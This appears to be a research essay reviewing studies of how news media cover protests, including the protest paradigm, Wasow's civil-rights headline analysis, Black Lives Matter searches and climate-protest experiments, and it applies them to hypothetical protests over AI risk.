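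The newspapers' matrix correlated at 0.82 with that of 149 people surveyed online and at 0.81 with that of 193 university students. Respondents chose words from a list of 30 rather than answering an open question. The survey took place about five months after the coverage. Cheng and Chan take the delay as a sign that the newspapers' influence was strong, but respondents in Hong Kong may have been remembering the movement itself.

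More recent research suggests that the match does not always hold. *Network Agenda Setting, or Networked Framing?* (2024) compared 19,112 video transcripts from four conservative American outlets with about 662 million YouTube comments, and its subtitle refers to "(Non)correspondence" between the two. *Revisiting Agenda-Setting Across Media Systems and Regime Types* cites work by Melek suggesting that network effects may not reach opposition supporters in polarised countries.

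Even so, the method suits the association route better than a ranking does, because one matrix can include both objects and attributes. *Setting the Agenda for a Social Movement* (2025) has already applied it to a protest movement, the 2018 #NeverAgain campaign. A study of AI could put "loss of control", "jobs", "protesters" and "eccentric" in the same matrix. If association were happening, the value in the cell linking "loss of control" and "eccentric" would rise in the news and later among people who had seen that news. Those people would also mention protesters when asked about the dangers of AI, even if the question didn't.

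Linking AI risk to eccentric protesters could make the issue seem more or less important. Guo, Mays and colleagues (2019), in *What makes gun violence a (less) prominent issue?*, matched coverage by 25 outlets to each respondent's news habits and surveyed the same people twice. Among conservatives, stories about individual events made gun violence seem more important when they came from mainstream outlets, but less important when they came from conservative ones. The effect of a story about a blockade might similarly depend on the outlet.

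### Inference

Readers' inferences about a protester affect what they believe about AI risk, but may not change which attributes are salient to them. A reader could think about loss of control as often as before but find it less plausible because the person warning of it wore a robot costume. A survey that only counted which attributes people mentioned would miss this change. Inference can also help protesters, since a reader may take a hunger strike as evidence of sincerity or a researcher's presence as evidence of knowledge. Most people cannot check claims about advanced AI themselves, so it is reasonable for them to consider who is making the claims, although a costume is poor evidence of whether that person is credible.

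The obvious test is to keep the message the same and change the messenger, as Bashir, Lockwood and colleagues did with feminism in a 2013 paper, *The ironic impact of activists*. In one of the main experiments, described in Episcopal Café's *Activists need an image makeover*, students read about either a "typical" feminist, who took part in rallies, or an atypical one, who held social events to raise money. They then all read an article about the obstacles women face, supposedly written by that feminist. Those who had read about the typical feminist tended to see her as more militant and eccentric, and were less inclined to get involved in women's rights. The researchers concluded, in a passage quoted by The Psychologist, that the most active campaigners may unintentionally put the public off.

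The experiment is a good model for research on AI protest, but its result is only indirect evidence about what people infer. It measured whether students intended to act, and a person can accept an argument without wanting to join the people who make it.

A version for AI could give all readers the same three paragraphs on loss of control. Some would be told that the author was a blockader in costume, others a blockader in ordinary clothes, and others a researcher who had never protested. All would then say what came to mind about AI and how likely they thought loss of control was. The effect would be inference if the costume lowered their estimates of that likelihood without changing what came to mind, and association if they began mentioning costumes when asked about AI.

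Measuring support for a cause would not distinguish between the two routes. In five of the six experiments in *The Activist's Dilemma*, negative reactions to extreme protest also lowered support for the movement's central cause, and either route would produce that result.

### Counting explanations

Researchers can reach opposite answers to the question "did protest make the danger salient?" depending on whether they count explanations of the danger or calculate the share of coverage that contains them. The following figures are invented.

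| | Before the blockade | Added by the blockade | During the blockade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly stories on AI risk | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Stories that explain a danger | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Stories that describe only the protesters | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Share that explain a danger | 60% | 20% | 47% |

Explanations rise from 60 to 70 but fall from 60 to 47 per cent of stories, so the answer is yes by count and no by share.

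The count is the right measure of what the blockade added to the news. It also shows whether the blockade displaced other explanations in newsrooms. Here it did not, since the original 60 are still there. If editors had dropped 15 of them to make room for the blockade, the total would have been 55. The count is also more informative about people who would otherwise have read nothing about AI risk, since any explanation is a gain for them.

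The share is the right measure of what a typical story conveys, and of what people learn if they read a fixed number of stories. Someone who reads ten randomly chosen stories on AI risk a week would see six explanations before the blockade and between four and five during it. Zhu would expect this drop to matter, having argued that more news outlets can increase the volume of news without increasing how much audiences can take in. But if the blockade made this person curious enough to read 13 stories a week, they would again see about six explanations. Ideally, researchers would measure how many explanations people read.

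The share also depends on the coverage before the blockade. If only 10 of the original 100 stories had explained a danger, the same blockade would have raised the share from 10 per cent to 13. Activists could get identical coverage of their protests in two countries and appear to have failed in the one where journalists already often explained the danger.

The result also depends on whether coders count the 40 stories that describe only protesters as stories about AI risk. If coders treat them as stories about a separate object, 110 stories on AI risk remain, of which 70 explain a danger, so the share has risen from 60 per cent to 64 per cent. A falling share in a study may therefore reflect only its coders' decision to count stories about protesters as stories about AI risk.

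## What does news about protests usually stress?

News about protests usually stresses what protesters did more than why they did it. Researchers have found this in coverage of wars, racism and climate change, but they disagree about how large the imbalance is. In one American sample, fewer than one article in ten treated the protesters' demands as legitimate, while on Belgian television, the issue behind the protest took up more than half the airtime. The gap comes partly from how researchers measure substantive coverage and partly from real differences between protests, news outlets and stages of a story.

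### The protest paradigm

Scholars call the usual pattern the protest paradigm. *News Coverage and Social Protest* (McLeod, 2007) describes it as a template that journalists learn in journalism school and then at work. Reporters tell the event as a familiar kind of story, such as a crime, a riot or a carnival, and rarely as a debate. They rely on police and other officials, so readers see the protest largely from the officials' side. They seldom cite polls to show what the public thinks, and more often hint at it by quoting a bystander or noting which laws and customs the protesters broke. They leave out the background that would explain the protest, so it seems pointless or irrational, which McLeod calls delegitimisation. McLeod also describes demonisation, in which reporters dwell on threats and on harms such as traffic jams, damage and the cost of policing.

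Bystanders are a poor guide to public opinion because they are people who did not join the protest. McLeod would prefer that reporters give that space to the protest's target, whom they often don't ask for comment. At a protest outside an AI company, reporters would question the company about the dangers of AI rather than ask passers-by about the noise.

*Here's Why the News Didn't Tell You What Protesters Really Wanted* (2024), an opinion article in Scientific American by researchers in the field, analyses an Associated Press report on the Gaza protests at Columbia University. Of the report's 27 paragraphs, 15 contained clashes, arrests, broken rules or nuisance, and one referred to the protesters' issues. Another four covered negotiations between the protesters and the university, which a more generous coder might also count as substance. The report was the top Google result for "Columbia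 protests" on 1 May, when police had just evicted the protesters, so it is an example of the protest paradigm and not evidence of how common it is.

### Why newsrooms work this way

Journalists can write such stories without disliking protesters. A report on a march is due the same day, and Wouters (2015), in *Reporting Demonstrations*, points out that finding sources on an issue and judging whether to trust them takes far longer than describing the march. Journalists also want to be balanced. The protesters' opponents are usually not there, so reporting only the protesters' argument would look one-sided, while counting arrests looks neutral.

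Police and government departments have press offices that are easy to reach, and journalists tend to treat official statements as credible without checking them. Smith, McCarthy and colleagues (2001) add in *From Protest to Agenda-Building* that editors prefer generalist reporters, who are cheaper and depend more on their sources. Journalists also need something new to report, so when people march against poverty, the story is about the march rather than the long-standing poverty.

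Danielle Kilgo, who studies protest coverage, told the *Columbia Journalism Review* that photographers consider the shot with fire in it their best, so viewers think everything is burning.

Other scholars blame media owners and advertisers, who have little interest in publicising attacks on business. Smith and colleagues tried to test this explanation but found too few reports on protests that threatened the economic order. This gap matters for AI protest because a halt to AI development would cost some very large companies a lot of money.

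### Four frames

Researchers often measure the paradigm by recording which of four frames appear in each article. Kilgo and Harlow examined sixteen US newspapers in *Protests, Media Coverage, and a Hierarchy of Social Struggle*. Kilgo gave CJR these figures for coverage of protests in 2017.

| Frame | What it covers | Share of coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Riot | Fires, damage, blocked roads and other disruption | 43% |
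| Confrontation | Arrests and clashes with police | 25% |
| Spectacle | Sensational, dramatic or individual stories | 50% |
| Debate | Grievances, demands and agendas | 22% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because one article can contain several frames.

"Riot" is a misleading label. Kilgo's definition includes protesters who block a highway, and Mourão, Kilgo and Sylvie (2018), in *Framing Ferguson*, likewise counted interrupted traffic and disrupted business. A quiet sit-in in an AI company's doorway would also count as a riot under that definition, so the 43 per cent is not the share of coverage that described violence.

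The debate frame is also broad, since a bare demand for a pause in AI development would count the same as an explanation of the danger.

### Washington and Brussels

Smith and colleagues distinguish selection bias, in which protests get into the news, from description bias, in how the news portrays them. They studied description bias in coverage of demonstrations in Washington, D.C., in 1982 and 1991, matching police records with reports in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and summaries of network television news. Only about 2 per cent of the city's demonstrations got any coverage.

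Coders judged whether each report was mainly episodic (about the event) or mainly thematic (about the issue behind it). Of 635 reports, 34 per cent were mainly episodic, 24 per cent mainly thematic and 41 per cent a mixture. Discussion of the issue averaged 2.47 on a scale from 0 (none of the report) to 6 (all of it). Smith and colleagues conclude that demonstrations do not appear to be an effective way for challengers to communicate. Their figures support this better for which protests get covered than for how reports describe them, because about two-thirds of the reports that did appear contained some discussion of the issue. The coverage also wasn't especially hostile, as coders found no slant in 73 per cent of reports, a slant towards the demonstrators in 21 per cent and one towards the authorities in 6 per cent.

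Conflict made reports less substantive. When a demonstration involved arrests or violence, discussion of the issue scored about 0.9 points lower on the seven-point scale, after the researchers controlled for the medium, the sources, the year and several issues. A counter-demonstration lowered the score by about 0.45 points.

Protesters' odd appearance seems to have done less harm to coverage of the issues. Thematic reports contained slightly more incidental detail, such as the weather or protesters' clothing, than episodic reports did (a correlation of 0.11), although the researchers had expected the opposite. Mentions of protesters' specific goals had almost no correlation with how thematic a report was (−0.05), so reports that included a demand were no more likely to explain the reasons for it.

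Quoting protesters may do little to make coverage less episodic. In the paper's tables, reports that relied on protesters, leaflets or banners were more episodic than those that relied on officials or experts, although parts of its text give the opposite result. If the tables are right, reporters may have been asking protesters about the protest and experts about the issue.

Even thematic coverage can leave out the protesters' arguments. Reports on demonstrations against the 1991 Gulf War were more thematic than other protest reports, but they discussed the protesters' issue less. Journalists used the demonstrations as an occasion for routine news about the war and seldom set out the case against it. A blockade over AI risk could similarly prompt a long article about AI companies' share prices.

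Wouters found a very different result in Belgium. Brussels police recorded 4,582 protests between 2003 and 2010, and 11 per cent of them reached the main evening news on the leading public or commercial channel. Wouters and three students assigned each second of airtime in 564 reports to one of three categories. The issue took up 58 per cent of the average report, the event 35 per cent, and personal testimony, such as a marcher describing life in poverty, 7 per cent.

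The method accounts for some of the difference. When the sound and the pictures conflicted, coders followed the sound, so a report that discussed pensions while showing people blowing whistles would count as thematic, whichever the viewer remembered. Wouters also suggests that Belgium's strong public broadcaster and strong civil society lead to more substantive news than in the United States. More than a third of the reports were about employment, and Belgian journalists had covered trade unions and their demands many times before. A group warning about AI would lack that advantage.

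### When reports have more substance

Tactics are the most consistent influence on how news covers protests. Boyle, McLeod and Armstrong (2012) found that protesters' tactics affected coverage in American and international newspapers more than their goals did, according to *How protest movements shape what media reports*, an article in the media-psychology magazine Div46 Amplifier. Earlier research had found that coverage of pro-life groups became more critical as their tactics intensified. Gruber (2021), in *Troublemakers in the Streets*, analysed 27,496 articles about domestic protests in eight British newspapers between 1992 and 2017 and found that violent protests got more delegitimising and less legitimising coverage.

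A group's goals also affect its coverage. In *The Influence of Level of Deviance and Protest Type on Coverage*, Boyle, McCluskey and colleagues studied coverage of protests in Wisconsin from 1960 to 1999. Protests for reform, even moderate reform, were more likely than protests for the status quo to get critical headlines and articles that focused on events. In the abortion research, too, each side fared better while the law was in its favour. A group that wants to halt AI development is asking for a large change, so polite behaviour may not be enough to earn it substantive coverage.

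Coverage also differs by cause. Kilgo and Harlow found that newspapers treated protests against anti-Black racism and for Indigenous rights as threatening more often than others, and gave them the least legitimising coverage. Newspapers gave much more attention to the grievances behind the Women's March and demonstrations against President Trump. Protests about health, immigrants' rights and the environment also got more favourable coverage than those about race. An article on Consortium News describes coverage of a protest in St Louis after a court acquitted a police officer who had killed a black man. The coverage focused on violence and arrests, mentioned police brutality a few times, and left the broader context until more than ten paragraphs down.

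News coverage of a protest may depend on who is protesting as well as on the cause. In *Anger, Fear, and the Racialization of News Media Coverage of Protest Activity*, Gause, Moore and Ostfeld (2023) analysed 638 transcripts of American television news about liberal protests. Broadcasts used more words associated with fear and anger when most of the protesters were not white. Only the liberal networks showed this difference, possibly because conservative networks used negative language about liberal protesters of any race.

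Large crowds tend to get better coverage, but not always more explanation. Wouters found that reports on big demonstrations gave a smaller share of airtime to the event and more to personal testimony, especially once the crowd passed 5,000. Wouters had expected these reports to dwell on numbers and traffic. McLeod found none of the usual riot or freak-show framing in the *Los Angeles Times*'s coverage of the immigrant marches of 1 May 2006. The newspaper quoted many marchers, and its tone was neutral or slightly favourable, but not one article explained the immigration dispute in detail.

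Less is known about the effect of a protest's target. *The power of protest in the media* (Scheuch, Ortiz and colleagues, 2024) examined seven months of British news about climate groups with similar goals and different tactics. The period included January 2023, when Extinction Rebellion gave up disrupting the public while Just Stop Oil and Animal Rising carried on. Actions against industry drew more coverage than actions against other targets, and actions aimed at the public drew more favourable coverage. More or kinder coverage does not necessarily explain more. Wouters found that the amount of explanation did not differ significantly between demonstrations against European institutions and those against Belgian ones.

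Outlets differ even when they report the same event. The Belgian public channel gave 62 per cent of an average protest report to the issue, and its commercial rival gave 52 per cent. The gap remained when Wouters compared only protests that both had covered. Gruber found that tabloids used legitimising frames less than broadsheets did. Scheuch and colleagues found that conservative publications were less favourable to climate protests and less accurate about them. Where people find their news may also matter. Harlow and Brown (2021) report in *Protest News and Facebook Engagement* that articles newspapers did not post to social media contained more delegitimising frames.

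Time improves coverage more clearly than most of these conditions. Mourão and colleagues coded 623 articles that five newspapers published in the four weeks around the first protests in Ferguson, Missouri, where a police officer shot Michael Brown in August 2014. In the four national newspapers, the share of mainly thematic articles rose from 7 per cent in the first week to 53 per cent in the fourth, and the share with a riot frame fell from 55 to 19 per cent. The local newspaper's coverage changed similarly.

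Mourão and colleagues attribute the early pattern to the habits of breaking news rather than to ideological hostility. Wesley Lowery of the *Washington Post* recalled that in the first 48 hours reporters stood on a street corner "waiting for all hell to break loose". The researchers' explanation is plausible, but the protests had also grown quieter by the fourth week, so there was less disorder to report.

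Even then, few articles took the protesters' side of the argument seriously. Only 8 per cent over the whole period contained what Mourão and colleagues call the legitimising frame, and all but three of those also contained a riot or confrontation frame. Yet 32 per cent of all articles discussed race, so journalists often wrote about the problem without presenting it as the protesters' case. That is a failure for a movement that wants recognition, but it may be good enough for one that mainly wants people to think about a danger.

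Court decisions can prompt a similar change. National newspapers' coverage of the protests over the deaths of Trayvon Martin in 2012 and Michael Brown in 2014 focused on tactics at first, then on grievances and demands after the legal system cleared the men who shot them. But newspapers seem to have learned little from the first case, since their coverage of the second did no more to legitimise the protests.

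Longer-term trends are just as uneven. Boyle, McCluskey and colleagues found in *Newspapers and Protest* that coverage portrayed protesters as less and less deviant between 1960 and 1999. *Mainstream protest reporting in the Contemporary Media Environment* (2021) found that the use of marginalising devices in five major American dailies changed little between 1998 and 2017. In Britain, Gruber found that a stable majority of articles used delegitimising frames while a growing number used legitimising ones, sometimes in the same article. The paradigm is therefore better understood as a strong tendency than as a fixed template, as Wouters also concludes.

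### Does winning coverage crowd out the demand?

Activists face a dilemma because the features that win coverage often crowd out the demand. A calm protest that explains its position makes a dull story, while a dramatic one gets reported, but the report is mostly about the drama. McLeod's example is the anti-pornography movement in Minneapolis, which local media largely ignored until demonstrators ransacked an adult bookshop. Wouters cites a general reason to expect this, which is that journalists will emphasise whatever makes an event worth covering.

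In Britain, disruptive climate protest seems to get more coverage than peaceful protest. Extinction Rebellion's four-day protest in April 2023 drew an estimated 60,000 people to London, and the Saturday march passed without an arrest. According to The Conversation's *Climate change protest*, neither the BBC nor Channel 4 mentioned the march on that evening's news. Days earlier, two Just Stop Oil supporters had got considerable coverage for throwing orange powder over a snooker table. In *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) found that British newspapers mentioned Just Stop Oil considerably more than Extinction Rebellion, Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth from March 2022 to March 2025.

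Much of this coverage did little to explain climate change. The news database Factiva most often classed articles mentioning Just Stop Oil as "Civil Unrest", followed by "Crime/Legal Action". "Climate Change" ranked far lower, just ahead of "Tennis". The *Daily Mail* used the term "eco-zealots" in 32 per cent of its articles about the group over two years. In the United States, the watchdog group Media Matters found that television coverage of climate protest centred on attacks on art and often failed to connect them to the activists' concern about climate.

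However, Scheuch and colleagues found that legal climate actions got more coverage than illegal ones, and more favourable coverage. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that only disruption makes news. The studies count different things, though. A small group that stages many stunts could get more mentions in total than a large one that holds a single march, even if a typical stunt gets less coverage than a typical lawful action.

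The Belgian data allow a closer test of whether disruption, defined as arrests, violence or blocked traffic, crowds out the issue. Disruption raised the share of a report that dealt with the event from 32 to 47 per cent, so the dilemma is real when measured by share. But reports on disruptive protests were also 31 seconds longer. They spent 34 more seconds on the event and only 5 fewer on the issue, and the 5-second drop was not statistically significant. Most of the extra time on the event was therefore added to the report rather than taken from the issue.

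Disruptive protests were also much more likely to appear on television. They made up 4 per cent of protests in the police records but 17 per cent of those in the news, which implies that they were roughly five times as likely to be covered as other protests. If reports on disruptive protests spent nearly as long on the issue as reports on other protests, disruption gained the issue more airtime per protest. Some of that advantage may be due to size, since disruptive protests tended to be slightly larger. The comparison also does not show whether these reports displaced others on the same issue.

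Just Stop Oil's disruption of sporting events produced a comparable gain. In July 2023, when the group targeted Wimbledon and the Ashes cricket series, 427 articles in British sports coverage mentioned climate change, compared with a monthly average of 157 for 2021 to 2024. In one of those articles, the football commentator Gary Lineker argued that climate change would disrupt people's lives far more than the protests did, and the *Daily Mail*'s headline was "Lineker defends the eco-clowns".

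## Can protest change which side of an issue people think about?

Protest can change which side of an issue people think about, and protesters' tactics seem to affect which side it is. In the 1960s, nonviolent protests by black Americans drew attention to civil rights, while violent ones brought headlines about riots. During Black Lives Matter protests, people looked up ideas such as "systemic racism" as well as the names of people police had killed. Experiments on disruptive protest have mostly tested instead whether dislike of activists spreads to their cause, and often it doesn't. But most of these experiments concerned climate change or other causes that people already knew well, and dislike of activists may be more likely to spread to a less familiar cause.

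### "Rights" and "riots"

The political scientist Omar Wasow studied black-led protest in the United States from 1960 to 1972 in *Agenda Seeding* (2020). The title is Wasow's term for how activists stage events to get an issue into the news and influence how reporters present it. Wasow expected the protesters' behaviour to matter more than that of the police. Journalists would write about rights if protesters stayed nonviolent, and more so if the police attacked, but would write about disorder if protesters used violence, whatever the police did.

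In December 1962 about 5 per cent of Americans named civil rights as the country's most important problem. By mid-1963 the figure was 48 per cent, but it then fell almost as fast. Concern about what Wasow calls social control, which includes riots and crime, reached about 41 per cent in August 1967.

To measure news coverage, Wasow collected 274,950 front-page headlines from seven newspapers, including the *Los Angeles Times*, the *Chicago Tribune* and the *Washington Post*. A computer counted each day's mentions of terms related to civil and voting rights, and of terms related to riots. Wasow left out the *New York Times* because one of the two protest datasets came from its index, so the newspaper would have supplied both protest data and headlines.

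Wasow then used a Granger causality test to check whether protest came before the headlines. The test predicts headlines from past headlines, then checks whether adding past protests significantly improves the prediction. An improvement doesn't prove that protest caused the headlines, since a third event could drive both at different speeds. Nonviolent protest predicted headlines, speeches in Congress and public concern about civil rights. Violent protest predicted headlines and speeches about riots. It did not significantly predict public concern about social control, although the two rose and fell together. Wasow suggests that a lag of one month may have been too long to show which came first.

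Wasow also ran 18 tests in which he expected no effect, such as whether nonviolent protest predicted headlines about riots or violent protest predicted concern about civil rights. Only one result was statistically significant, about what chance would produce. This is the study's best evidence that tactics affect which side of an issue becomes prominent. If protest of any kind only drew attention to race in general, nonviolent protest should have led to more talk of riots too.

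Articles about violent and nonviolent protests also used different words. Wasow drew a random sample of 500 protests, 385 of them nonviolent, and searched newspapers for reports from the following three days. "March" was about two and a half times as common in articles about nonviolent protests, and "shot" was about three times as common in articles about violent ones. Among articles that mentioned a store, 46 per cent of those about nonviolent protests described it as the object of a boycott or sit-in, while 77 per cent of those about violent protests contained "riot". Some of this difference is unavoidable, because a reporter can hardly describe looting without using the word. The comparison shows that different events led to different news, but it is weaker evidence of whether journalists would frame the same event in different ways.

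Comparing protests at which only one side used violence is more informative. When police attacked nonviolent protesters, the articles still used the language of rights, although the protest paradigm would predict stories about clashes.

In agenda-setting terms, civil rights and riots could be two objects, since the polls asked people to name problems. They could also be two attributes of one object, black protest. Either way, a newspaper reader who worried about rights had different remedies in mind from one who worried about riots. Wasow compared nonviolent protest with violent protest, not polite protest with disruptive protest. He counted sit-ins as nonviolent, although they broke the law and interrupted business. The study therefore gives activists no reason to think that a blockade will do worse than a march.

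### Did the protests cause the change?

Most of the argument over *Agenda Seeding* concerns votes. Wasow compared counties that were at least 90 per cent white and found that a nonviolent protest within 100 miles in the two years before an election raised the Democratic share of the presidential vote by about 1.6 percentage points. Nearby violent protest lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points. Wasow also simulated the 1968 election without the 137 violent protests that followed Martin Luther King's assassination. Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat who lost to Richard Nixon, won about 75 per cent of the simulations.

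Places where people riot may differ from other places in ways that also affect how they vote. Wasow used rainfall to separate the effect of violent protest from these differences. People are less likely to gather in bad weather, so rain in the week after the assassination made violent protest less likely for reasons unrelated to local politics. He estimated that violent protest lowered the Democrats' vote share by 5.6 to 7.9 points in the overwhelmingly white counties.

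The method works only if rain affected votes solely through protest. In *Rain, rain, go away*, Mellon reviewed 289 studies and counted 194 potential violations of that assumption in research that uses weather this way. Wasow partly addressed the problem by finding that rain earlier in April, and rain after 10 April, when few protests took place, had no significant relationship with the November vote. This makes it unlikely that wet counties simply vote differently. It is weaker evidence against a coincidence in a single week, because a storm covers neighbouring counties together, and a region that was turning against the Democrats for other reasons could have happened to be dry that week.

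The rainfall analysis concerns votes rather than headlines, and Wasow had no county-level news data to test whether coverage changed those votes. The claim that tactics changed what people thought about depends instead on the timing of protests, headlines and polls. Mellon's objection therefore doesn't undermine this claim, but the rainfall analysis doesn't support it either.

Other critics doubt how far the findings apply. Ryan Enos told Stanford Social Innovation Review that racial attitudes and politics have changed a great deal since the 1960s, and that the destruction then was far greater than what Americans see today. A writer in Current Affairs (2020) accepted Wasow's empirical findings but thought the research framed the issues badly. That complaint has some merit, because nobody planned the uprisings of April 1968 as a campaign, so it is odd to read the results as advice on which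 tactic to choose.

### From names to ideas

Headline counts measure an issue's prominence but reveal little about the ideas people connected with it. Dunivin, Yan and colleagues came closer to measuring those ideas in *Black Lives Matter protests shift public discourse* (2022). They listed 41 terms, including victims' names, slogans, historical figures and policies, drawn from activists' statements, sociological theory and their own observation of protest. They then compared Google searches for these terms during four waves of protest between 2014 and 2020 with searches at other times.

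In the first wave, in 2014 and 2015, searches rose in every category except policy and white supremacy. Searches for some policy terms rose in 2016. The protests after George Floyd's murder in 2020 brought the largest increases in every category except white supremacy. Dunivin told the radio station KNKX (2022) that people first looked up particular killings or victims, then concepts like "systemic racism" by 2016, and "prison abolition" and "redlining" (the practice of denying loans and services to black neighbourhoods) in 2020.

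The third wave, in August 2017, followed a far-right rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, and is the most useful for studying attribute agenda-setting. Searches about white supremacy rose sharply, searches for victims did not, and searches in the category that included "Black Lives Matter" fell. People seem to have looked up what that particular protest was about, since the categories should have moved together if larger protests just produced more searches of every kind.

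Some of the interest lasted. Dunivin and colleagues compared visits to Wikipedia pages from August to December 2020 with the same months of 2019, to account for the many students who look up racism for school. Visits grew most for the pages on Black Lives Matter, prison abolition and systemic racism, and fell for "Prison reform". Visits to Martin Luther King's page rose only slightly, while visits to the pages of the more radical Angela Davis and Stokely Carmichael rose a lot.

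Dunivin and colleagues take this as a sign that protest made the movement's radical ideas more visible. It could partly reflect what people didn't already know. Few Americans need to look up King in an encyclopedia, but someone who has just heard of "prison abolition" for the first time may well look it up in disbelief. Dunivin said in the University of Washington's *How Black Lives Matter protests sparked interest can lead to change* (2022) that the protests "got people to care", but searches can't show that, because opponents search too.

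The effect of the protests is also hard to separate from the effect of the killings that prompted them. A video of a police officer killing a man would have led people to search Google even if nobody had marched. The vocabulary was also already spreading, and by about 2005 books had begun to mention mass incarceration much more often. Dunivin and colleagues allow for this by describing protest as abruptly making certain terms more prominent in conditions that were already becoming favourable.

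Protest also spread the opposing vocabulary. Use of #AllLivesMatter and #BlueLivesMatter on Twitter rose and fell with #BlackLivesMatter, though at a much lower level. By the end of 2020, each had fewer than 1,000 tweets a day, compared with more than 10,000 for #BlackLivesMatter.

Protesters against AI could expect something similar at first, with people searching for StopAI or for whoever had just been arrested. Searches for Black Lives Matter's policies and theories did eventually rise, but this took several years, and the largest increase came with protests far bigger than any against AI.

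On 13 September 2021, the British group Insulate Britain began protesting for home insulation. The psychologist Colin Davis searched British newspapers and reports in *Just Stop Oil* (2022) that mentions of "insulation" doubled in the following months. He did not count "Insulate", so the group's name could not inflate the total. But an article about a traffic jam would still count if one sentence said what the protesters wanted. Gas prices were also rising steeply that autumn, which gave newspapers a separate reason to write about insulation. The doubling is good evidence that the demand got into print more often, but it does little to show that readers thought about it.

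### Disliking the activists but not the cause

Experiments can separate the effect of protest from that of everything else in the news. In 1999 Douglas McLeod and Benjamin Detenber showed people one of three television reports that differed in how far they supported the status quo. All three covered the same anarchist protest, so differences in viewers' reactions came from the reporting. Viewers of the more supportive reports were more critical of the protesters, identified with them less, and were less critical of the police.

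Davis used this effect to test whether people judge a cause by its advocates. If they do, reports that make protesters look bad should also reduce support for their demands. In experiments with British, American and Polish participants, unflattering reports of protests about racial justice, abortion rights and climate change lowered support for the protesters but did not change support for their demands.

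Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025), in *Worth the Risk?*, varied the tactic instead of the reporting. In June 2023, 1,698 people in Germany read an invented news story about a climate protest at the transport ministry in Berlin. In one version, activists demonstrated in the park beside the ministry. In another, they blocked the street next to it, and in a third, they blocked the street and a driver attacked them. Participants then rated their support from 1 to 11.

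Support for the activists' actions averaged 8.0 for the protest in the park, 5.9 for the blockade and 5.6 for the blockade with the attack. A drop of more than two points is large on such a scale. Yet the three groups hardly differed in their support for the demands, their feelings towards other climate activists or their willingness to vote for the main parties. The driver's violence did not significantly increase sympathy for the protesters, unlike the police attacks in Wasow's account.

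The researchers preregistered the experiment, publishing their hypotheses and methods in advance. The sample was weaker because it consisted of volunteers from social media and an email list, 67 per cent of them men, and leaned left. This bias is less worrying because Joly and colleagues found much the same pattern when they looked separately at centre-right voters, women and regular car users.

Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two experiments by Jarren Nylund and colleagues, one with 178 Australian psychology students and the other with a politically representative sample of 511 people in Britain. Participants read about either a peaceful rally with placards or activists who blockaded a building and spray-painted it. The building was either a fossil fuel company's headquarters or a place where ordinary people shop. In both experiments,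 participants thought the extreme activists more immoral, identified with them less and supported them less. But in the British experiment, which asked about climate change in more detail, those who read about the extreme protest were more concerned about climate change and more inclined to act than those who read about the rally. The choice of target did not affect how participants judged the activists.

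These studies measured support and concern, which differ from salience. Clara Vandeweerdt measured salience more directly, with an open question about the most important political issues. According to the University of Copenhagen's *The Paradox of Climate Protest* (2025), some participants first read a news article about either a motorway blockade in Denmark or the interruption of a televised snooker match in Britain. They were 10 to 19 per cent more likely to name climate change than those who read no article, but their general concern about it was no higher.

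An increase straight after reading is fairly weak evidence, because almost any article about the climate might bring the subject to mind. It does show that a story about a snooker match can make people think about the environment. Boiled Frogs' *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports a British trial that addresses another weakness, the use of one or two hand-picked stories. The researchers randomly selected 100 real articles about disruptive environmental protests, giving widely read ones a better chance of selection, and compared 2,573 people who had each read one with 649 who had not. The environment again became more salient, and the other effects were mixed but mostly favourable. Because newsrooms had published these stories, the result makes it harder to argue that ordinary protest coverage completely distracts readers from the issue.

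Even this experiment tested only whether people thought about the environment. None of these experiments tested which features of it came to mind, so they support second-level agenda-setting only indirectly.

The evidence from donations is less clear. Bechtoldt, Testori and Beersma (2026), in *Do Words Matter?*, paid 1,907 British participants for a tedious counting task, then let them donate part of their earnings to a climate charity. Participants had first read a neutral or negative report about moderate or radical activists. Those who read a negative report were slightly less likely to donate. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052), and the study could not reliably detect effects smaller than about four percentage points. Hostile coverage may therefore reduce donations a little, but people mostly seem to separate the cause from its activists even when their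 own money is involved.

### When the cause suffers too

The main evidence on the other side is Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff's *The activist's dilemma* (2020), which reports six experiments with 3,399 participants in total, according to Psyciencia. The experiments covered movements on the left and the right, including animal rights, anti-abortion and anti-Trump groups. *The activist's dilemma* defines a protest as extreme if people see it as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both. Participants read about either an extreme protest, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property, or a more moderate one. In every experiment, those who read about extreme protest supported the movement less.

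Feinberg and colleagues found that observers judged extreme protest immoral, so they felt less emotional connection with the movement and identified with it less, which reduced their support. The protest harmed the movement's central cause in five of the six experiments, largely regardless of people's previous views. Feinberg said in Science Codex's *Extreme action costs popular support for protest movements, new study finds* that extreme protest against Donald Trump even made people more willing to support him.

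Activists do not seem to expect this. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that the same researchers surveyed 121 activists and found that all but seven were at least somewhat willing to take extreme action. The activists generally believed it would win the public over.

The preprint *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports that extreme tactics reduced support for policies to limit climate change as well as for the movement itself. Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* studied 4,757 people who already cared more than average about animals. It raises the possibility that blockades of fast-food drive-throughs worsen attitudes to animals, and that repeated protests would worsen them further.

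The findings disagree partly because researchers counted different tactics as extreme. In one of Feinberg's scenarios, animal rights activists drugged a security guard to break into a laboratory. Davis suspects that protests may harm their cause only when they involve a threat of violence. That would reconcile much of the evidence and fit Wasow's findings, but it doesn't explain everything, since Feinberg and colleagues also tested blocked roads.

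The studies also define the cause differently. Vandeweerdt found that Danes who read about the blockade, a protest against new motorways, became more likely to support building them but no less concerned about climate change. Whether the protest appears to have harmed the cause therefore depends on whether a study asks about motorways or climate concern. In attribute agenda-setting terms, the problem became more salient while the activists' remedy lost support. An AI blockade might similarly get people thinking about loss of control while reducing their support for a ban on recursive self-improvement.

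James Ozden objects that in experiments such as *Feinberg et al., 2020*, every participant reads about a protest, whether it is moderate or radical, whereas in real life far more people hear about radical ones. A blockade could therefore do more for a cause than a march even if it persuaded a smaller share of the people who read about it.

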